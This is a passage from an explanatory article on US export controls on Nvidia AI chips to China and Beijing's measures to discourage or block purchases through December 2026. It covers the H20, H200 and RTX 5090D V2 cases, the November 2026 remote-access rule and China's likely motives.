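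Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne. If customs valued them at the sale price and the tariff applied to all of them, the US government would have collected about $600 million, far more than the H20 deal could have produced. Kress announced a halt in shipments in November, but she gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

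### US policy in December 2026

| Sale | US policy |
|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin chips to China | Barred |
| H200 to China | Licence after case-by-case review, with a 25% tariff; Nvidia no longer ships it |
| H20 to China | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required since November 2026, with an exemption for US-based companies that meet reporting rules |
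| Advanced chips for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required since November 2026 |

The last two rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau released this rule, which is mainly about renting chips, on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad because the bureau had held since 2009 that cloud computing is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

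An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users.

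This limit is much stricter for large operators than the cap that Nvidia reportedly imposed on its data-centre partners. A partner with 10,000 H200s could sell 49% of its capacity to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's cap, but those 4,900 chips would be more than six times the government's threshold.

The five countries in the table need licences because the bureau considers them likely routes for diverting chips to China. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to order advanced processors from foreign factories. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but that was never enforced.

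In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned the same week after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The affair may have hastened the rule, but lawyers had long expected one, and no public evidence shows that the affair changed its contents.

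Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to protect relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Congress may limit the administration's discretion over such decisions. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would write the principle of the November rule into law. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips. The bureau is accepting public comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

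## How Beijing discouraged and blocked purchases

### Summons, guidance, orders and customs blocks

Since July 2025 the Chinese authorities have discouraged or blocked purchases of several Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, often without publishing anything. News reports tend to call all these measures bans, but the measures differ in what they forbid and in how much an outsider can verify.

| Measure | Effect on buyers | Evidence an outsider can have | Example |
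|---|---|---|---|
| Public summons | Forbids nothing, but warns them off the product | The regulator's own statement | H20, July 2025 |
| Purchase guidance | Discourages orders, sometimes only for certain uses | Unnamed sources or a leaked notice; later, Nvidia's sales figures | H20, August 2025 |
| Order to stop buying | They must cancel orders they have already placed | Unnamed sources at the companies or their suppliers; later, Nvidia's sales figures | RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 |
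| Customs block | They cannot legally import the product | Customs documents and importers whose shipments are refused | RTX 5090D V2, May 2026 |

Guidance from regulators can work much like an order, because a large Chinese internet company needs their goodwill and would be unwise to ignore them.

### The H20 in July and August 2025

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip. The CAC published no technical evidence, but it pointed out that American politicians wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

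Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

Nvidia's denial doesn't prove much, because the company would presumably deny a secret backdoor even if one existed. But the H20 uses the same silicon die as the H100, so a backdoor in the silicon would probably affect Nvidia's American customers too. A backdoor in the H20's built-in software would be harder to rule out. The American tracking bill concerned future exports, so it wasn't evidence about the H20s that Nvidia was then selling.

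In mid-August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security. The FT reported that regulators had also informally discouraged large technology companies from placing new orders. The authorities did not publish this guidance.

### The September 2025 stop order

On 15 September China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, which China had approved with conditions in 2020. The finding could lead to a fine, but it did not block purchases of Nvidia's chips.

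The FT reported on the RTX Pro 6000D two days later. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), the FT cited three people familiar with the matter who said the CAC had told companies including TikTok owner ByteDance and the online retailer Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders.

The FT's first version apparently described an order against "all" Nvidia AI chips. Bloomberg corrected its own summary because the FT had removed that reference. The broader claim remains in Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025), which reported that regulators had banned the biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, "including" the RTX Pro 6000D. The corrected FT story supports an order against only the RTX Pro 6000D, on top of the existing guidance against the H20.

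Huang told reporters in London that he was disappointed but would be patient, because China and the US had larger matters to settle. He said Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. He didn't dispute the report, which makes it more credible, though he may have known only what Nvidia's customers had told the company.

### Sales after Washington's reversal

Nvidia reported in August 2025 that it had sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. Beijing can hardly have caused this, because Washington had promised licences only two weeks before the quarter ended and issued none until August.

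The next quarter is a better test of Beijing's influence. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The unsettled 15% payment to the US government may have delayed some shipments, but Beijing's guidance against the H20 probably reduced sales more, because buyers had previously been eager for the chip.

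Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China did not reach that range until the quarter ending in October 2026, when they came to $2.4 billion. By then the company was selling the much more powerful H200.

### The gaming card: Wu and Acton's story

On 19 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), Wu and Acton reported that China had blocked imports of the RTX 5090D V2 graphics card. They cited a customs document showing that officials had added the card to a list of banned goods on 15 May.

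AI developers were buying the V2 because they could not easily get anything better. Washington barred Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, and Beijing was holding up the H200. The Next Web explained that the V2 needed no American licence and that buyers could install many of the cards in racks for training and inference. The V2's TPP is about twice the H20's.

The RTX 5090 D v2's main weakness is its 24 gigabytes of memory. A 70-gigabyte model would barely fit on three cards and leave almost no room for users' conversations. Mujtaba writes in *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* that some AI companies were reportedly refitting the cards with 48 gigabytes. Two of the refitted cards could hold the same model with 26 gigabytes to spare.

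Mujtaba also relayed the best corroboration of the FT's story, which came from the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC. HKEPC's trade sources said customs had told Chinese circuit-board makers that it would not clear the card, and had told logistics companies that the card would get no import permits. Like the FT's sources, they are unnamed, but they seem to be different people, and they describe how the block affected importers.

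One manufacturer told HKEPC that the block would not help Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia had already limited the card's AI performance. The manufacturer thought Beijing more likely saw the weakened card as an insult. This was a guess about officials' motives, and the claim that the block would not help Chinese chips is doubtful, because AI companies were buying the card despite the limit and some might otherwise have bought Chinese chips.

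Huang was in Beijing on the day of the listing, as part of President Trump's state visit. Tom's Hardware suggested that China may have been signalling that it did not need America's weakened chips. But Huang joined the delegation late, after Trump phoned him only days before the listing, and boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Alaska. If officials had prepared the measure before then, they could not have timed it to embarrass him, though they could have timed it for Trump's visit, which they knew about. Either way, the visit did not persuade Beijing to wait. Huang told Bloomberg TV that he still expected the market to open "over time".

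When The Next Web covered the story, Chinese customs had published no notice, Nvidia had made no statement about the block, and its legal basis was undisclosed. There has been no public sign since that Beijing has denied the report or lifted the block. However, a customs block does not remove cards already in the country, and the retailer JD.com had been selling the V2 on a page for "AI GPUs" until the media noticed.

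### The H200 deadlock

Beijing told technology companies early in 2026 to pause H200 orders, and the State Council, China's cabinet, began reviewing the security of chip supplies, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Licences granted by Washington by May allowed each buyer up to 75,000 chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that American records later released by a House of Representatives committee listed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all marked "Approved, not shipped".

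The American licences required buyers to use the chips in China, while the Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to use them abroad. Buyers therefore risked either breaking the licence terms or angering Chinese regulators.

Beijing began to relax its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. On 14 July, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

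In August the FT reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest to stay outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Regulators did let companies send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there. This was a way round the deadlock because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the city has its own customs system. However, Hong Kong has few data centres and limited power for them, as the local news site now Finance noted in *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, its summary of the FT's story. Companies could also order chips for the mainland, subject to approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

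Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, in a story AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia and its partners probably still owned most of them, unless the estimate was too high. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales that quarter had covered all 600,000, the price would have been only $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

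The same Reuters story suggests that Chinese companies wanted many more chips than they could get. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier.

### Why Beijing did it

Chinese officials' worry about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off is a more convincing explanation for discouraging purchases than security. It explains the State Council's review, and the US had shown in April 2025 that it could cut off supply when it restricted H20 exports. The main source for the security explanation is the CAC's summons. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, they would have had good reason to keep them out of government systems, but they have since let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of H200s.

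Support for Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, is the best-supported motive. The FT gave it as the reason for keeping H200s outside the mainland. The Next Web reported that Beijing had justified its instructions by saying that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips now matched the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D for the relevant work. The July policy, as described by The Information, also fits this motive, since officials would allow H200s for training but wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

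But Beijing does not seem to be shutting Nvidia out completely. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a newer export-compliant card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* attributed Nvidia's poor deliveries to a supply shortage. Beijing may be tolerating these orders because Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips.

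The evidence that Beijing restricted purchases to gain **leverage in trade talks** is mostly timing. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) noted that the stop order came days after the competition finding, which China had announced while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. But if Beijing mainly wanted concessions, it should have eased the restrictions after winning some. Instead, it still held back the H200 after Trump approved the chip, and it blocked the gaming card during his visit.

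The FT reported in August 2025 that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. He had said that the US would not sell China even its third-best chips, and had also commented about getting Chinese developers "addicted". The offence may help explain why the authorities turned against the H20 so soon after Washington allowed it, but it does not explain well why restrictions were still in place more than a year later and covered a much better chip.

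### China's position in December 2026

China has not published a general policy on Nvidia's chips. Reports suggest that it approves small batches of H200 imports but withholds approval for large ones. There is no sign that it has withdrawn its guidance against the H20. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips, so the stock in Hong Kong may be all that Beijing could still let in.

The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to use chips abroad, as Beijing had wanted. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that IFP had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Heritage Foundation commentary, which argued that Beijing wants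 to be rid of Nvidia eventually but needs its chips for now. If so, losing rented chips might push officials to release more of the H200s in Hong Kong.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the new rule and would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and other minerals that American manufacturers need, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

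Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, who returned as chief executive later in November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "a huge victory" for the Chinese, but the newspaper found no evidence that it had prompted the extension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and could still act later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.
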